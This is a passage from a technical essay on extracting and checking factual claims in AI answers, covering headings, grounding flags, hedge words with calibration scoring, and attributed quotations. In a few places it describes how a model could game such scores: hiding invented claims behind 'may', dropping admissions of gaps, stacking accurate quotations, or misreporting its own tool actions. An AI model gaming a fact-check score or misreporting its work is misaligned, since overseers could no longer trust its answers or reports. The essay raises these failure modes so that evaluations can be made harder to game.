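The extractor has to return statements that make sense on their own, so it can turn a heading such as "Key themes" into one only by adding a subject and a verb. Song and colleagues list "All My Sons has key themes" among SAFE's claims, which may well have been a heading or a list introduction. SAFE also extracted "As always, there is some disclaimer", although its relevance check later removed it. The 3.2 in "3.2 is a number" could have been a measurement, a software version or a section number, and the claim no longer shows which.

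Ordinary sentences can produce trivial fragments too. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, used FActScore's method to split a sentence about Harrison Ford's birth into fragments that included "1942 is a year" and "July is a month". True fragments like these would normally raise a score, but this test counted a sentence as supported only if every fragment was supported, and the correct sentence about Ford failed. The example doesn't identify which fragment caused the failure, but a passage about an actor is unlikely to contain evidence that July is a month.

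Deleting headings altogether would cause other errors. In the NFL summary, the heading "2026 NFL Draft Schedule (All Times ET)" comes before the entry "Round 1: Thursday, April 23, 8 p.m." The extractor correctly combined them into a claim that names the event and the time zone, neither of which appears in the entry. Headings are therefore more useful as context for other claims than as claims themselves. The prompt that Xu and colleagues used takes roughly this approach, leaving out headings, bullet labels and formatting artefacts unless they are part of a factual claim.

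List introductions and advice are harder to recognise because they are often complete sentences. "Climate change has had several significant economic effects, such as:" asserts that the effects exist, but it contains no claim under Metropolitansky and Larson's rules. The list that follows names the effects, so counting the introduction too would credit the answer twice for much the same information.

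Advice usually contains nothing to check, but it can mention a fact in passing. The same guidelines include a sentence that recommends industry events, "as demonstrated by Jane's experience at the Tech Networking Club". Annotators were to count it as containing a claim, because someone could check whether Jane had that experience. A detector that discards all advice would miss this claim.

### How often this happens

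Metropolitansky and Larson left 8% of lines out of their sentence-level results because they were invalid, such as fragments and list introductions. They also checked the extracted claims for the same faults and found that only 1.1% were invalid. That figure understates the problem, because an extractor can turn an invalid line into a well-formed claim.

The published totals can be used to calculate how many well-formed claims came from invalid lines. One test removed all invalid claims and every other claim from an invalid line, so the number of these well-formed claims is the total removed minus the number of invalid claims.

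| System | Claims extracted | Invalid claims | Well-formed claims from invalid lines | Share of all claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 24,185 | 544 | 855 | 5.8% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 224 | 1,095 | 4.5% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 69 | 58 | 1.0% |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 2 | 53 | 0.7% |

Across the four systems, about 2,060 of the 2,900 removed claims were well-formed, so a filter that catches only badly formed claims would have missed most of them. Some of the removed claims were probably legitimate, since a bullet point that is not a full sentence can still make a claim when read with its introduction. But the table leaves out spurious claims from advice and other complete sentences.

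Xu and colleagues' more recent audit of Google's summaries used Grok 4.1 Fast to extract claims. Two annotators reviewed 1,379 claims from 100 summaries. One rule was that a claim must state a fact about the world, not about the source itself. The annotators found errors of any kind in 24 claims, and eight of these, or 0.6% of all the claims reviewed, broke this rule.

This suggests that a current model with a detailed list of exclusions rarely makes the mistake. The estimate is rough because only 15 of the 100 summaries contained any wrong claim, and the eight may have come from a few of them. Search summaries also probably contain fewer greetings, apologies and offers of help than chatbot answers.

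### Dates and version details

Some metadata makes a claim. "Updated 3 May 2026" is either true or false, so a detector is not necessarily wrong to extract it. Finding the right evidence is difficult because it depends on what the date refers to. If it refers to the Harwick report, a fact-checker needs the file's version history. If it refers to the summary, they need a record from the system that produced the summary.

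A developer can sometimes supply such a record. For instance, the labels that Google Cloud accepts with each source text could include the date of the text's last revision. This would help with the date of the report but not the date of the summary.

Dates also affect how a fact-checker should read the rest of an answer, because traffic figures and job titles change. In an example from *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, a model wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was a free agent as of March 2023. The evidence mentioned only earlier periods of free agency, but the verifier accepted the claim.

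Xu and colleagues describe a related problem with summaries of the weather and school closures. Their software saved the cited pages at a different time from when Google wrote the summary, so a correct statement could seem wrong. They used keywords to find and exclude such cases. It therefore makes sense for an extractor to keep an update date as context for the other claims, even if the verifier cannot check the date.

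### Google's flag for sentences that need no check

Google's service uses a "grounding check required" flag to mark boilerplate instead of deleting it. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the answer is "Here is what I found. Titanic was directed by James Cameron." The flag is false for the first sentence, and the answer gets a support score of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another answer, with two supported facts and no introduction, also gets 0.99, so the introduction apparently doesn't lower the score.

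If the flag were wrongly set to true for "Here is what I found", the service would look for evidence and find none. In another example, an answer with one supported and one unsupported sentence scores 0.54, so a harmless introduction could nearly halve the score of a two-sentence answer. In a twenty-sentence answer, it would lower the score by about five percentage points, since the score roughly tracks the share of supported claims.

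The opposite error is to set the flag to false for a sentence that makes a factual claim. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a technical reference page for the service, such a sentence gets no grounding check. An invented fact in it would not lower the score.

Sentences that mix an introduction with a fact are especially risky because the service gives each sentence a single flag. If it exempted "Here is what I found about the bridge, which closed in 2019" because of the introduction, the closure date would go unchecked.

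A high score can therefore mean either that the sources support the answer or that the service exempted the sentences they don't support. This matters when a developer uses the score to filter answers. Google Cloud says every response includes a support score, so an answer made up entirely of exempt sentences would presumably get one too.

Google Cloud's guide gives no error rate for the flag. A developer could estimate one by reading a sample of exempt sentences and a sample of checked ones. Reading only low-scoring answers would reveal boilerplate that the service wrongly checked but miss most of the facts it wrongly exempted, because those don't lower the score.

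### "I could not find the cost of repairs"

The last sentence of the Harwick answer reports that something is missing. Liu and colleagues' prompt for TriQua excludes phrases such as "Here is the summary" and "Statements about what the model cannot find". Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines and the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* also exclude such statements, but the broader definition in *To Call or Not to Call* could include them.

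The main argument for excluding remarks about the answer itself from fact-checking is that the source documents do not record the model's search. If a model wrote that it could not find something, a verifier would find no evidence for that statement in the documents. The answer would then score lower than if it had not mentioned the gap. A model trained on that score could learn to stop admitting gaps.

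The argument for including remarks about the answer in a grounding score is that they can be wrong or misleading in ways that matter. Suppose an answer says that a report doesn't give the cost of repairs, but the cost is in an appendix. Someone who trusted the answer might stop looking for it, and a score that excluded the remark would not reveal the problem.

A separate check would deal with both concerns. The fact-checker could leave the remark out of the grounding score and search the report for a repair cost. If it found one, it could warn the user that the model had missed it. The search would have to cover the whole document, because a cost missing from a few retrieved passages may still appear elsewhere. In their test on biographies, Liu and colleagues gave the verifier the ten most relevant passages for each claim, which would not be enough to show that something is absent. Xu and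 colleagues gave their verifier all the text they could extract from every cited page.

The wording of a remark determines which evidence could settle it:

| Statement | Subject | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "I could not find the cost of repairs." | The model's search | A record of the search |
| "The report does not give the cost of repairs." | The report | The full text of the report |
| "The cost of repairs is unknown." | What people know about the cost | Outside sources, such as the city's accounts |

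The published prompts differ on statements that don't mention the model. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* drops the words "little else is known about her current whereabouts" from an example about a woman named Lina Medina because they report a lack of information. But Liu and colleagues keep "no toxic chemical spill has been reported" in an example about an explosion at a chemical plant. Keeping it seems right, because people living nearby might rely on it. The verifier should look for a source that explicitly says so, though, because a source that never mentions a spill doesn't show that nobody has reported one.

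Excluding a remark about what a model cannot do can also remove a checkable claim. In another example from Liu and colleagues, an answer begins with a remark that the model cannot give a single maximum range for the Boeing 777 because the range depends on the variant. The example output omits the whole sentence, including the reason, although a reader could check it against the aircraft's specifications. Little is lost here because the answer later gives different ranges for two variants, but another answer might include the reason only in the omitted sentence.

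### Reports of the model's own actions

Models that use tools often describe what they have done, in statements such as "I searched the full report", "I ran the tests and they all passed" or "I emailed the city engineer". These statements are specific enough to check, but the source documents rarely contain the evidence.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* defines a verifiable claim as one that can be assessed against "reliable external knowledge", such as Wikipedia or Google Search. Neither source would show whether a model opened a particular file an hour ago, so a detector that applies the definition strictly would skip the model's statement that it did. A more permissive detector would extract the statement, and the verifier would probably mark it unsupported even if it were true.

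The right evidence is a log in which the software running the model records each tool the model used, what it entered and what came back. To check "I searched the report for the cost and found nothing", a program could look up whether the model searched, which words it used and what the search returned. If the log contained no search, the statement would be false even if the report gave no cost. If the model searched for "cost" and the report used "expenditure", the statement could be accurate even though the model had missed the figure. "Here is what I found" also implies that the model looked for something, so it could be misleading if the model had no access to a search tool or documents.

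A log can show that a model opened a file, but not that it "carefully reviewed" the contents. The log also needs to come from the software, because the model's own account of its work could repeat the same false statement. Even a complete log would not show whether the bridge is safe, so a fact-checker should report two separate figures, one for claims that the documents support and one for actions that the log confirms.

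## Hedged statements

In "Corrosion may have weakened two cables," the writer makes a claim about a bridge and uses "may" to show how sure they are of it. A fact-checker can remove the hedge and check the remaining claim, discard the sentence, or keep the hedge and check whether the evidence justifies that much confidence. All three approaches appear in published systems, and some systems mix them in a single prompt.

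### Commitment, quantity and possibility

Hedge words can qualify different parts of a statement. In the corrosion sentence, "may" weakens the writer's commitment to the claim. In "about 40,000 vehicles a day", "about" makes the number approximate, but the writer may be entirely sure of the statement. A count of 39,200 would make it true, but a verifier that received the claim without "about" might reject it.

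In "the star can reach 600 rotations per second", the claim is that this speed is possible for the star. One reliable measurement at that speed would prove it, regardless of how confident the writer was.

*An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* has separate labels for the speaker's confidence (high, mid or low), for hedge words such as "approximately", and for whether a number is accurate, an estimate or obscure. The categories still overlap. The scheme marks "up to" as a hedge in a sentence about a grant of up to 4,000 shekels, although 4,000 could be the exact legal maximum.

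The phrase "potentially carcinogenic" is also ambiguous. It could express the writer's uncertainty or report how a health agency has classified a chemical. Liu and colleagues keep the phrase in an example in their extraction prompt, "Paraxylene is potentially carcinogenic". Keeping it seems safer because the verifier can then look for evidence under either reading.

### Removing the hedge

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained language models to make fewer factual errors. When an answer contains "may be", "might be" or "could be", they instruct the extraction model to give "the factual association, typical usage, or commonly reported function". Under this rule, the corrosion sentence would probably become "Corrosion has weakened two cables". The Harwick report states only that weakened cables cannot be ruled out, so the verifier would mark a careful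 summary as unsupported.

The rule applies only if the claim is traceable to documentation, community consensus or reputable user reports, and the prompt excludes "pure speculation". But the extractor receives only the user's request and the model's answer, without search results, so it has to predict whether documentation exists, which is largely the verifier's job. It will probably extract a well-known side effect of a drug, but it has no basis for judging a claim about two cables on a local bridge. The extracted list could therefore lean towards hedged statements that are easy to support.

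The reward that Chen and colleagues propose compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and is 1 unless something in the answer contradicts them, so the verifier's input still includes any hedges. They do not use the extraction prompt for this reward, but they do use it for a rival reward based on VeriScore and to measure how often the trained models make errors in long answers. In that measurement, a wrong statement containing "may" can count as heavily as one without it, and training a model on such a score would do little to encourage hedging.

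If a fact-checker ignored every statement containing "may", a model could avoid checks by adding the word to anything it had invented. Removing hedges before checking prevents this, and it also means that statements writers hedge out of habit, such as "smoking may be harmful", still get checked. But with the hedge removed, that sentence is rated fully accurate, even though it understates the evidence.

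Liu and colleagues treat dropping a hedge as an extraction error. They have a language model judge whether each extracted claim follows from the source, and they instruct it to fail any claim that drops "might", "could", "probably" or "likely". In their example, a software update that "could potentially fix the bug" must not be described in the extracted claim as fixing it.

They ran this test on their own system, TriQua, on VeriScore, and on RefChecker, an older system that stores each claim as a subject, a relation and an object. The claims came from 200 long GPT-4 answers on varied subjects, and two models acted as judges:

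| System | Claims that follow from the source, judged by Qwen3.5 | Judged by GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| VeriScore | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| RefChecker | 92.9% | 90.6% |

RefChecker does worst, perhaps because its format leaves little room for qualifications. Lost hedges explain only some of the failures, which also include invented details and overgeneralisations. However, the percentages cover all claims, and most claims come from sentences without hedges. If one claim in fifty came from a hedged sentence, an extractor could remove every hedge and still score 98%.

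### Discarding the sentence

Metropolitansky and Larson publish several of Claimify's decisions along with the model's reasons. Claimify rejected "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan" because "could" indicated a speculative outcome and the sentence asserted no current fact. It kept the part of another sentence saying that logging, mining, grazing and climate change threaten some organisms, but removed the part saying that these organisms "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts".

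These rulings are sensible for vague forecasts, because no fact-checker could say today what would count as revolutionising lifespan. The forecast about the organisms is also conditional, and if conservationists step in, nobody will find out what would have happened without them.

Claimify does not reject sentences just because they contain a particular word, such as "can". It kept the claim that an explosion can spin a neutron star at up to 600 rotations per second, but its prompt lists a sentence saying that networking events "can be crucial" among those with nothing to verify. The prompt also leaves a sentence about economists' differing forecasts unchanged, presumably because someone can look up what the economists predicted.

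The corrosion sentence falls between these cases. It contains "may" but is about the present state of two cables. Claimify's reasons for rejecting the transplantation sentence only partly apply to it, so it is hard to predict what the program would do.

Benchmark scores cannot show whether such a ruling is right, because the annotators' guidelines and Claimify's prompt both exclude speculation, with the same example about AI in healthcare. If the annotators and Claimify both rejected the corrosion sentence, the benchmark would count the rejection as correct and record no missed claim.

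Liu and colleagues' prompt shows that a single system can keep some hedged text and discard other hedged text. It keeps "potentially carcinogenic", but the expected output for a complaint about a city initiative that "will likely destroy local businesses" is an empty list. The complaint is mostly opinion, though someone could later count how many businesses closed.

Discarding hedged sentences can also make a model look more accurate than it is, if the model hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions, avoids a similar problem with refusals. It counts a refusal as a random answer given with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions.

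### Keeping the hedge

When a fact-checker has a source document, it can keep the hedge fairly easily by checking whether the document justifies saying "may". The table below compares the treatments for four statements about the cables that the Harwick report could have contained, assuming the report and the answer refer to the same two cables.

| What the report states | Hedge removed | Sentence discarded | Hedge kept |
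|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening cannot be ruled out | Unsupported | No verdict | Supported |
| Engineers measured weakening from corrosion | Supported | No verdict | Supported, but understated |
| Engineers found both cables sound | Contradicted | No verdict | Contradicted |
| Nothing about the cables | Unsupported | No verdict | Unsupported |

Removing the hedge gives the wrong verdict in the first row and hides the understatement in the second, where a reader who sees "may" might wait for another inspection when the cables already need repair.

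The last row addresses the concern that models could use hedges to avoid checks. A document that never mentions the cables gives no reason to suspect them, so an invented claim about them is still unsupported even if it says "may".

The verifier needs a way to compare degrees of confidence. The parliamentary scheme uses one from earlier linguistic work, which labels each event as certain, probable or possible, and as having happened or not. "May have weakened" and "cannot be ruled out" both fall under "possible". If the answer had used "probably", the verifier could have reported that this was one step too strong.

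### Ten statements, four of them true

Checking hedged statements against the facts is harder than checking them against a document. If a writer says that cables "may have weakened" and an inspection finds them sound, the writer was not necessarily wrong, because the statement allowed for that result. A fact-checker can judge a model's use of "may" only by checking many statements.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the statements it makes with 70% confidence should be true. The usual measure is expected calibration error. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) defines it as the average gap between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy across ten confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

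Suppose a model's output contains ten claims hedged with "may," and four of the claims are true. A fact-checker that removes the hedges gives the output a score of 40%, the same as if the claims had been stated as facts, while one that discards hedged sentences has nothing to score. If "may" means a probability of 0.4, the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so its calibration error is zero.

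Calibration alone is a weak test because a model can be well calibrated without telling true statements from false ones. Suppose a second model makes the same ten statements but gives 90% confidence to the four true ones and 10% to the six false ones. Its calibration error is 0.1, since its confidence should have been 100% for the true statements and 0% for the false ones. That error is higher than the first model's, although the second model's answers are far more useful.

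The Brier score corrects this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)².

Lower scores are better. The first model scores (4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) ÷ 10 = 0.24, and the second scores 0.01. Stating all ten as certain facts would score 0.6.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. An equation in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) makes the reason clear. If a statement has a probability *q* of being true and the model reports *r*, the expected penalty is

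(*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The model's report affects only the first term, which is zero when *r* equals *q*. When *q* is 0.4, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.4, 0.40 for reporting 0, and 0.60 for reporting 1, so excessive caution and bluffing both increase it. The usual grounding score has no term for confidence, so it cannot distinguish a bluff from an honest guess.

Ten "may" statements are far too few to judge a model's calibration. If four of the ten are true, the model's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Even with 40 true out of 100, the range would be roughly 30% to 50%. The evaluator must also distinguish false claims from claims without evidence. If it counts both as false, a calibrated model will look overconfident.

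### What hedge words convey

If four of ten statements hedged with "may" turn out to be true, an evaluator shouldn't conclude that "may" means a probability of 0.4, because choosing the number after seeing the results could make any model look calibrated. The number has to come from a separate source, such as a survey of readers, but readers disagree about how likely "may" implies something is.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe, so "may" might suggest a higher probability in a sentence about bridge cables than in one about peeling paint.

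Current models interpret expressions of likelihood roughly as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 such expressions. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models' numbers also varied most for this word.

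The evidence suggests that models are worse at using hedging words accurately than at understanding them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions from earlier studies. They then had models answer questions using such expressions, and calculated which number for each expression best predicted whether the answers were correct. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, that number was zero for "likely" and 0.355 for "very likely", compared with 0.853 for "very likely" among people.

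The exact values look unreliable. "Can", "very likely" and "reasonable to assume" all have the same value, which suggests that the method had few examples of each. The broader result is more convincing. Duan and colleagues used the human values to predict which answers were correct, and their predictions were better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school maths problems.

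Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each model uses a given hedge to express a consistent level of confidence. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. In tests of 13 models on 11 datasets, the confidence behind a given hedge was fairly stable within one kind of task, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across tasks, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

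Different hedges also conveyed much the same confidence. Most models seemed to rank them consistently from task to task, but much of that consistency came from including sentences with no hedge. Without them, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedged was therefore often more informative than which hedge it chose.

This is a good reason not to use one fixed dictionary for all models and tasks, but it doesn't justify removing the hedge, because checking the statement without it treats "may" as a probability of 1.0. The table below applies several readings of "may" to the ten statements, using figures for "possible" as rough substitutes.

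| Reading of "may" | Origin of the number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | Lowest human figure for "possible" | 0.293 |
| 0.37 | Human average for "possible" in Petridis and colleagues | 0.241 |
| 0.42 | Human average for "possible" in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* | 0.240 |
| 0.51 | Model average for "possible" in Petridis and colleagues | 0.252 |
| 0.89 | Highest human figure for "possible" | 0.480 |
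| 1.00 | Hedge removed | 0.600 |

The three averages give almost the same score, and even the most extreme human readings score better than removing the hedge. The result would be different if nearly all the statements were true, because "may" would then understate how likely they were to be true.

### Metrics that score expressed uncertainty

Some recent metrics reward well-placed doubt. *UNCLE* (2025) asks models for long answers that cover a list of specific points. It first tests which points each model knows, then measures how many of the points the model expressed doubt about were ones it didn't know. Each point counts as either certain or uncertain, so the metric cannot show whether "probably" would have been better than "may".

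Other researchers have models output their confidence as a number. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model gives each claim in a long answer a confidence between 0 and 1, and training aligns those numbers with how often the claims are correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier penalty to a reward for correct answers, which preserves the incentive to report honest probabilities. Numbers remove the need to interpret hedge words, unless the model then turns a number such as 0.4 into "may" for the reader.

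Even research on calibration sometimes uses metrics that don't measure it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) proposes a method for making models take their own confidence into account when writing long answers, but its main metric, VeriScore, has no term for confidence.

None of these metrics measures whether the confidence expressed by hedge words in an ordinary long answer matches the evidence. A developer could do part of this with existing tools by keeping hedges in the extracted claims, labelling each claim as hedged or unhedged, and reporting how often the claims in each group are true. If both groups are true equally often, the model's hedges don't help readers identify which claims to doubt, regardless of what probability "may" stands for.

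## Quotations and attributed statements

Like a hedge, an attribution changes what the writer is claiming. In "Ruiz said the bridge is safe," a fact-checker can test both the attributed claim, that Ruiz said it, and the content, that the bridge is safe. The table shows the possible results, assuming the evidence is good enough to settle both.

| Did Ruiz say it? | Is the bridge safe? | Test of the attributed claim only | Test of the content only | Test of both |
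|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Supported | Supported | Real quotation, true content |
| Yes | No | Supported | Contradicted | Real quotation, false content |
| No | Yes | Contradicted | Supported | False quotation, true content |
| No | No | Contradicted | Contradicted | False quotation, false content |

The Harwick answer belongs in the second row, at least judging by the source report, which quotes Ruiz but disagrees with her. A fact-checker that checks only whether Ruiz made the claim would mark the sentence as supported. But the answer never mentions the disagreement, so a reader could think the report concludes that the bridge is safe. Under this policy, a model could fill an answer with accurately quoted false statements by other people and still get a perfect score.

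Testing only the content penalises accurate reporting. If two witnesses at an inquiry contradict each other, a faithful summary has to include at least one false statement and would lose marks for it. Corrections would also be penalised. An extractor could take "The bridge closed in 2019" from "Some websites wrongly say that the bridge closed in 2019", and the verifier would then count the error against the answer that corrected it. This policy also misses the case in the third row, where a model invents a quotation whose content happens to be true.

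Checking both whether a source made a statement and whether the statement is true works only if the program keeps the two results separate. If it requires both to be true for a single "supported" verdict, it will reject accurate quotations of false statements. A sensible default is to count the attribution in the grounding score and show the verdict on the statement itself beside it as a warning.

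### "Said", "showed" and "claimed"

Checking only whether the source made a statement is too lenient when the writer also vouches for its content. The verb often determines whether the writer does. "Ruiz said the bridge is safe" leaves the writer's own view open, while "Ruiz showed that the bridge is safe" commits the writer to it, because nobody can show something that is false. If the bridge is unsafe, the second sentence is wrong even if Ruiz published a long study arguing otherwise. "Ruiz claimed that the bridge is safe" suggests that the writer has doubts, so a finding that the bridge is unsafe would not count against the writer.

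An extractor that changes the reporting verb can change the claim. Tran and colleagues instruct their extraction models to keep the original verb and never to rewrite "reported intentions as factual events". Under that rule, the models must not change "The city said it would repair the cables" to "The city repaired the cables".

Researchers can disagree about what a word commits the writer to. Metropolitansky and Larson examined an answer containing the claim that the special theory of relativity "arose from Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed". GPT-4o listed the constant speed of light as a separate piece of information. They counted this as an error because it turned one person's viewpoint into a general assertion. But people can recognise only what is true, so the writer does seem to endorse the claim about light. The objection would be much stronger if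 the wording were "Einstein's belief".

With a neutral verb such as "said", the surrounding text matters more. If a user asks whether the bridge is safe and the whole answer is "Ruiz said it is", the user will probably take that as a yes. If the next sentence is "Drivers therefore have nothing to worry about", the writer is relying on Ruiz being right, and the fact-checker should count the bridge's safety as a claim to check. It should not do so if the next sentence is "The report disagrees with her". A program that looks at one sentence at a time can't tell these cases apart.

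### Rules for keeping the speaker

*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators rewrote each claim so that someone who had not read the original article could check it. Under the guidelines, they had to remove unnecessary references to a speaker, so "Says 'Monica Lewinsky Found Dead' in a burglary" became a plain statement about her death. They had to keep the speaker if the dispute was over whether the person had said the words. About 10% of the claims concern a quotation, and about 7% concern whether a public figure holds a certain position.

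The rule works for this dataset because each annotator had an article explaining what was in dispute. The annotators also recorded the speaker in a separate field, so later users can see who made the statement. A program that checks a chatbot's answer has no such article, and it can't determine whether a reader will doubt that Ruiz said this or that she was right.

The guidelines also cover quotations that annotators cannot trace. If the supposed speaker has many other statements on record, but neither this one nor a paraphrase of it, annotators can label the claim as refuted. If they find no statements by the person, they should choose "not enough evidence". An invented quotation is therefore easier to refute when it is attributed to a president than to a local engineer like Ruiz.

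*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* uses the simpler rule of always keeping the speaker. Its prompt treats "X predicts Y" as a checkable fact about what X said, even if Y is speculative, but excludes unattributed speculation in the answer. Liu and colleagues treat opinions similarly, excluding only those "without attribution".

Under both rules, attributing an uncheckable statement to someone can make it checkable. Nobody can verify the advice "Be nice to nerds", but a fact-checker can look up whether Bill Gates gave it, and the dataset built by Schlichtkrull and colleagues includes the claim that he did. A model could therefore raise its score by quoting more people instead of answering the question, because ten accurately quoted opinions produce ten supported claims.

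In Google Cloud's example, the service accepts the statement that Toronto is the capital of Ontario, both on its own and when attributed to Wikipedia, the source's labelled author. It rates "Government of Ontario claims that Toronto is the capital of Ontario" as less grounded, although Google Cloud doesn't give the scores. The Ontario government presumably does say this, but the supplied text contains no evidence of it.

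The bare statement passes in this example because the source itself asserts it. The Harwick report, however, only quotes Ruiz, so it supports "Ruiz said the bridge is safe" but not "The bridge is safe". A poor verifier could wrongly accept the second claim because the words "is safe for another decade" appear in the report. Google Cloud also recommends breaking long source texts into smaller ones. If the quotation and the report's disagreement with it ended up in different pieces, a verifier that relied on the piece with the quotation would have no evidence that anyone disagreed with Ruiz.

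*Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023) describes a program that splits complex sentences into simple ones. Given a sentence saying that Obama announced he would resign his Senate seat, the program labels the resignation as the core statement and the announcement as context, on the grounds that the content is more meaningful than the fact that someone said it. It links the two with an "Attribution" label. A fact-checker that used this link could check both the resignation and the announcement, but one that used only the core statements would check just the resignation.

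Dropping an attribution is sometimes harmless. Under the annotation guidelines in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), annotators remove phrases such as "The video shows" from claims about a video. They also label each claim with the timestamps of its evidence, which keeps it tied to the video. Similarly, a program that checks a summary against the Harwick report alone could remove "The report states that" without losing much. Removing "Ruiz said" is different because the report attributes the statement to her without presenting it as fact.

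### Where an attribution ends

Even a rule that always keeps the speaker's name in a claim doesn't determine how much of a sentence to attribute to that speaker. One sentence in Metropolitansky and Larson's study begins "According to CNN", describes solar power as one of the best potential solutions to the climate crisis, and ends with a forecast that it could become the main source of US electricity "as early as 10 years from now". The forecast could be CNN's or the writer's own. If it is CNN's, a fact-checker would need to confirm that it appears in a CNN article, but if it is the writer's, they would need to compare it with energy forecasts.

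Claimify dropped the whole sentence because it couldn't resolve the ambiguity from the context and because nothing in the answer gave a start date for "10 years from now". The first half of the sentence means the same thing on both readings, so a less strict program could have kept it. A program could also check both readings and drop the forecast only if the verdicts differed.

Two examples in Claimify's prompts show how fine these judgements are. In one, John Smith highlights the importance of collaborations between disciplines, "which can drive advancements" by combining different perspectives. The prompt labels the sentence ambiguous because the "which" clause could be Smith's view or the writer's. In the other, John stresses the value of open communication and gives the example of Project Alpha, "which aims to double customer satisfaction". The prompt attributes this clause to the writer.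 The grammar is almost the same, but a project's target looks like background information, while the benefits of collaboration sound like something Smith might have said to support his point.

The second prompt calls it "critical" to keep the context when a sentence indicates that someone said something, but its examples don't always do this. In one, California's senate "points out" what its school bill recommends, and the expected claims describe the bill without mentioning the senate's statement. The loss is small here because a fact-checker can read the bill, but a model that learns from the example could also leave out attributions that matter.

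A quotation of more than one sentence can also lose its speaker. Suppose an answer contains "The bridge is safe. It will last another decade," followed by "said Ruiz". A program that splits text at full stops would separate the first sentence from Ruiz's name. Claimify's selection step can use later sentences as context, but when Metropolitansky and Larson ran the system, they gave the steps after it only the five preceding sentences. The step that writes the claims would therefore receive "The bridge is safe" without Ruiz's name, unless the answer had mentioned her earlier.

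News articles often name the speaker after the quotation. *DirectQuote* (Zhang and Liu, 2021) labels 10,279 direct quotations in news articles. The speaker came before the quotation in 46% of cases and after it in 39%, and the rest had no speaker who met the paper's criteria. When the speaker came after, the name was probably often in the same sentence as the quotation, so an extractor would lose the name in fewer than 39% of cases.

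### Indirect speech, fiction and examples

Zhang and Liu distinguish direct quotations, which reproduce a speaker's exact words, from indirect ones, which paraphrase them. A mixed quotation does both, as in the Harwick answer, where only "is safe for another decade" has quotation marks. The form affects what a verifier should look for. If Ruiz said the bridge "should last ten years", an indirect quotation could be fair, but the quotation marks would be wrong. An extractor that removes the quotation marks makes the claim easier to support and hides the misquotation. The extractor also needs to keep any hedge inside the quotation, since "probably safe" and "safe" are different statements.

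Even people struggle to mark mixed quotations consistently. Zhang and Liu first included them but later limited the dataset to direct quotations containing at least one full clause, because annotators confused mixed quotations with other parts of the sentence. Quotation marks can also signal irony rather than speech, as in *the "safe" bridge lost two cables*. An extractor that produced "The bridge is safe" from this would reverse the writer's meaning.

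Claims about fiction work like attributed statements, with the story in place of the speaker. "In the novel, the bridge collapses in 1950" is a claim about a novel, and a fact-checker can test it by reading the book. Without "In the novel," it becomes a false claim about a bridge. Fiction also loses its context outside fact-checking software. One claim in Schlichtkrull and colleagues' dataset, that Florida police arrested a couple for selling golden tickets to heaven, began as an April Fool's joke. For about 2% to 4% of the claims in each part of the dataset, the fact-checkers' method included tracing the claim to satire.

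Some sentences in an answer are only examples. A model explaining grammar might write "The bridge opened in 1950" to illustrate the past tense. The sentence doesn't assert that any bridge opened then, so extracting it would produce a spurious claim. But if the model adds "This sentence is in the past tense", that is a real claim, and the fact-checker needs the example as context to test it.

A model may also repeat what the user said, as in "You mentioned that the bridge closed in 2019." The evidence for this statement is the conversation, which a fact-checker limited to source documents may not have. If the fact-checker checks only whether the bridge closed in 2019, it penalizes the answer for any mistake the user made. But if the model goes on to write "Since the bridge closed in 2019, traffic has moved to the tunnel", it is asserting the date itself, and the fact-checker should count the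 error.

A verifier that can see the conversation may still confuse whether a person said something with whether it is true. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested whether language models could confirm that people held beliefs they had just stated. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. It tended to judge whether the belief was true instead of whether the person held it. Newer models may do better, but a developer should test for this before relying on a model to check attributed claims.

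### How often extractors drop the speaker

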